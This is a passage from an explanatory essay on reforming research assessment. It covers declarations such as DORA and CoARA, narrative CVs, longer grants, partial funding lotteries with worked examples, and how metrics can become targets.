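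This evidence also supports using the share of a department's papers that are highly cited. A department can raise its output count, but not this share, by publishing more weak papers. However, British reviewers and citations agreed when funding depended on the reviewers. If funding depended on citations, researchers would have more reason to cite their friends. Traag and Waltman mention this danger and do not recommend replacing the REF's reviewers, though they think that in some fields low agreement between reviewers and citations is a poor argument against replacing them.

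### Declarations and what they changed

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), from 2013, calls for judging research on its own merits rather than by the impact factor of the journal it appears in. The Leiden Manifesto, a set of ten principles from 2015, addresses a wider range of misuses of metrics. For example, it calls for protecting locally relevant research, which may suffer when universities reward publication in international journals.

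According to The Scholarly Kitchen, over 2,000 organisations and 20,000 individuals support DORA, up from about 570 and 12,300 in 2015. University College London has moved its promotion criteria away from journal metrics. But about 40% of universities in the United States and Canada mention the impact factor in their promotion and tenure policies.

The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a European agreement of July 2022. *Global initiatives to improve research publishing* (Hardiman Library, 2025) summarises the agreement's core commitments. Members promise to recognise diverse contributions, rely mainly on qualitative evaluation, stop using journal and publication metrics inappropriately, and keep university rankings out of research assessment. They must publish an action plan within a year and, according to CORDIS, complete one review of their own practices by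 2027.

Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* reports that more than 800 organisations had signed the CoARA agreement by early 2026. All 13 Dutch research universities had joined, but only 2 of the country's 37 publicly funded universities of applied sciences. The tool's creator warns that a signature doesn't show how seriously an organisation takes the agreement. The reviews due by 2027 should be more informative, although members will report on themselves. Neither DORA nor CoARA can compel anyone, unlike the Chinese ministries that restricted cash payments for papers.

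### Selected works and narrative CVs

Reading only a few works from each researcher removes most of the reward for splitting a study into several papers. In the earlier example, a researcher could publish either six fragments worth 1 unit each or one full study worth 10. A committee that judges only the best two works would score the fragments at 2 and the full study at 10, provided it can tell what each work is worth.

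Italy used this approach in its assessment of research from 2011 to 2014, asking each university researcher for two works. It still had to assess 118,036 publications and used almost 13,000 reviewers, although metrics helped in the sciences. The British exercise also assesses selected works, and these can become targets too. In 2017–18 each four-star publication was worth about £10,000 a year to a university, and each three-star publication about £2,000. Selected works are a better target than a paper count because an extra weak paper earns nothing, but universities still have a strong reason to want work that looks four-star to a panel.

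Counts also leave out much of what researchers do, such as training students, advising governments and looking after shared data. A narrative CV lets researchers describe these contributions in prose. Funders in the Netherlands, Ireland, Luxembourg, Switzerland, Britain and the United States were among the first to adopt the format, according to *What goes in a funder's Narrative CV?*.

Changing the format of a CV doesn't necessarily change how reviewers judge it. DORA's *Narrative CVs* reports that some reviewers keep using the old criteria even when funders explicitly caution them not to, sometimes because they think the criteria suit the project and sometimes because they resent being told how to define quality. The narrative format may also favour people who write well about themselves. *Generative AI can and should accelerate research evaluation reform* warns that AI can make a modest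 contribution sound impressive, and suggests giving more weight to letters from people the researcher has mentored. Such letters would be harder to fabricate, though students may not feel free to criticise a supervisor whose support they still need.

A randomised trial could show whether narrative CVs change who gets hired. Ioppolo, Hampton and Abel have piloted one at the University of Cambridge, comparing narrative CVs with standard ones in real competitions for postdoctoral jobs. Earlier studies looked at grant applications or imaginary vacancies.

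### Several measures and longer grants

Using several metrics together reduces the influence of any one bad measure and can reveal differences that a single measure hides. Zheng and Hutchins (2026), in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, compared two ways the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research. Grants to universities were more cost-effective at producing papers and citations, but the agency's own researchers were better at producing work that influenced medicine. Someone who looked only at papers would have missed the second result. But a set of metrics can't determine how many papers a clinical advance is worth. Wilsdon and colleagues also doubted that any set of numbers, however broad, could replace the judgements of REF panels.

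Longer grants address the pressure to show results quickly. The best evidence for longer grants is still the comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists, although HHMI also gave its investigators more freedom. Wang calls this comparison the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work, and cites a 2025 study in which NIH reviewers seemed to penalise applicants for grant renewal who changed direction.

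Suppose a funder can support 300 projects at a time. It can start 100 a year if grants last three years, but only 50 if they last six. Scientists who already have grants would apply half as often under the longer grants, so competition wouldn't necessarily get worse in the long run. But a newcomer would have fewer chances in any one year, and a poor funding decision would last twice as long.

### Drawing lots among fundable proposals

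In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random. This addresses the inconsistency of review panels. If two proposals differ by less than the reviewers' likely error, ranking them takes time, leaves room for favouritism and reveals little about which is better.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas in health research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe the procedure:

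1. Applicants send a six-page proposal without their names.
2. Three panel members each decide, yes or no, whether the idea is both potentially transformative and viable.
3. Proposals with at least two yes votes enter the pool.
4. A spreadsheet gives each of them a random number, and the council funds them from the smallest number upwards until the money runs out.

Between 2013 and 2019, the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications. The lottery then funded 56 of the remaining 86. In 2016 and 2018 it had no effect, because the budget covered every proposal in the pool. So even in this well-known lottery, experts made most of the decisions, and any bias they had would have affected who reached the draw.

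The Swiss National Science Foundation saves the draw for close cases. It estimates each proposal's quality from the reviewers' scores, along with a range that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. If it can afford three proposals, the third-highest estimate becomes the provisional funding line. In this invented example the line is 4.5:

| Proposal | Estimate | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
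| A | 5.5 | 5.1–5.9 | Funded |
| B | 4.8 | 4.3–5.3 | Lottery |
| C | 4.5 | 4.0–5.0 | Lottery |
| D | 4.4 | 3.9–4.9 | Lottery |
| E | 4.2 | 3.8–4.6 | Lottery |
| F | 3.0 | 2.6–3.4 | Rejected |

A's whole range is above the line and F's is below it. The other four ranges include the line, so the foundation picks two of those four at random, and each has a 50% chance.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder who fully trusts its statistical model never needs to choose at random. If one proposal's expected quality is higher than another's, giving them equal chances lowers the expected quality of what gets funded. A lottery makes more sense if the funder can't put reliable probabilities on its errors and wants to guard against the worst case. A funder might also want a lottery to reduce bias or save time, but it would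 need evidence to know whether a lottery does either.

The results so far are mixed. When Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in New Zealand, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% wanted it for other grants. Applicants still had to convince the panel, and three-quarters said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent on their application.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots for its small grants since 2022. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to Asian or British Asian researchers rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose just as much, from 13% to 19%, so the change was probably mainly in who applied, not in how fairly the academy treated them. The lottery could still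 have helped by making people who expected a panel to reject them more willing to apply. But total applications rose by about 70%, which gives assessors more to read. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to judge the research.

A German foundation that funds new ideas in higher education saves time by holding a lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters, drew 500 at random, and invited only those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if every willing applicant had written a full proposal. The higher estimate relies on what applicants said they would have done, so it may be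 too high. The drawback of the lottery is that an excellent idea had less than a one-in-ten chance of being read in full.

None of these results shows whether a lottery picks better research than a panel. Wang's study comes closer. It found that if a computer-science conference had accepted some of the 10,625 papers it rejected, choosing those with the highest average review scores would have yielded more citations than choosing at random. So reviewers' scores contain some information even about rejected work. But Wang drew from all the rejected papers, while funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check, among which scores should matter less. When extra money allowed the American heart and lung institute to award 165 grants below its usual funding line, those grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above it. These findings support the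 Swiss practice of drawing lots only near the line.

### When judgement becomes the target

Hobma argues that qualitative criteria will also become targets if competition stays intense. A funder that asks for narratives may end up rewarding good storytellers, and agencies may start writing the narratives for a fee. Whatever the criteria, researchers who meet them keep their jobs and train the next generation. Hobma therefore wants to reduce competition through more secure careers, more funding and more encouragement for researchers who care about the work for its own sake.

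In the earlier example of fragments and full studies, scarce jobs push up the reward for each paper, because one more success may decide whether someone has a career. Hobma's proposals would lower that reward. If researchers also came to care more about the work as a result, it would take a larger reward to make them abandon full studies. The proposals would work whether researchers are judged on narratives or on papers.

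Competition is also expensive. Luebber and colleagues estimated that a conventional contest would have used up working time worth 26% of the money on offer. But competition is hard to reduce. If a government doubles the number of posts, the number of candidates for each might fall from ten to five, but it will return to ten if universities then train twice as many doctoral students. Someone must still decide who gets the secure jobs, and Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests that security weakens one reason to work hard. The evidence from HHMI and tenure makes Hobma's proposal plausible, but neither case shows what would happen if a whole country's researchers faced less competition.

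### Describing a system and rewarding people

A count is much safer when nobody gains by raising it. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used New Zealand's grant lottery to study how grants affect the people who win them. They followed 88 researchers for an average of almost four years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly range from a third fewer to 39% more.

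Counting papers was reasonable here because the winners were chosen by chance. Any habit of splitting one study into several papers should have been about equally common in both groups, and so should have made little difference to the ratio.

India's 2018 rule for professors used the same kind of count to reward people. A candidate one paper short could qualify by splitting a study into two papers. Other candidates' papers would not offset the extra one, because the committee judged each candidate against a fixed number.

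A paper count used to describe research can become an incentive if funding depends on it. If New Zealand's council announced that future budgets would depend on how many papers its grant winners published, the winners would have a reason to split their studies into more papers that unsuccessful applicants would not have. The next comparison between the two groups would then favour the grants even if they had done nothing for the research.
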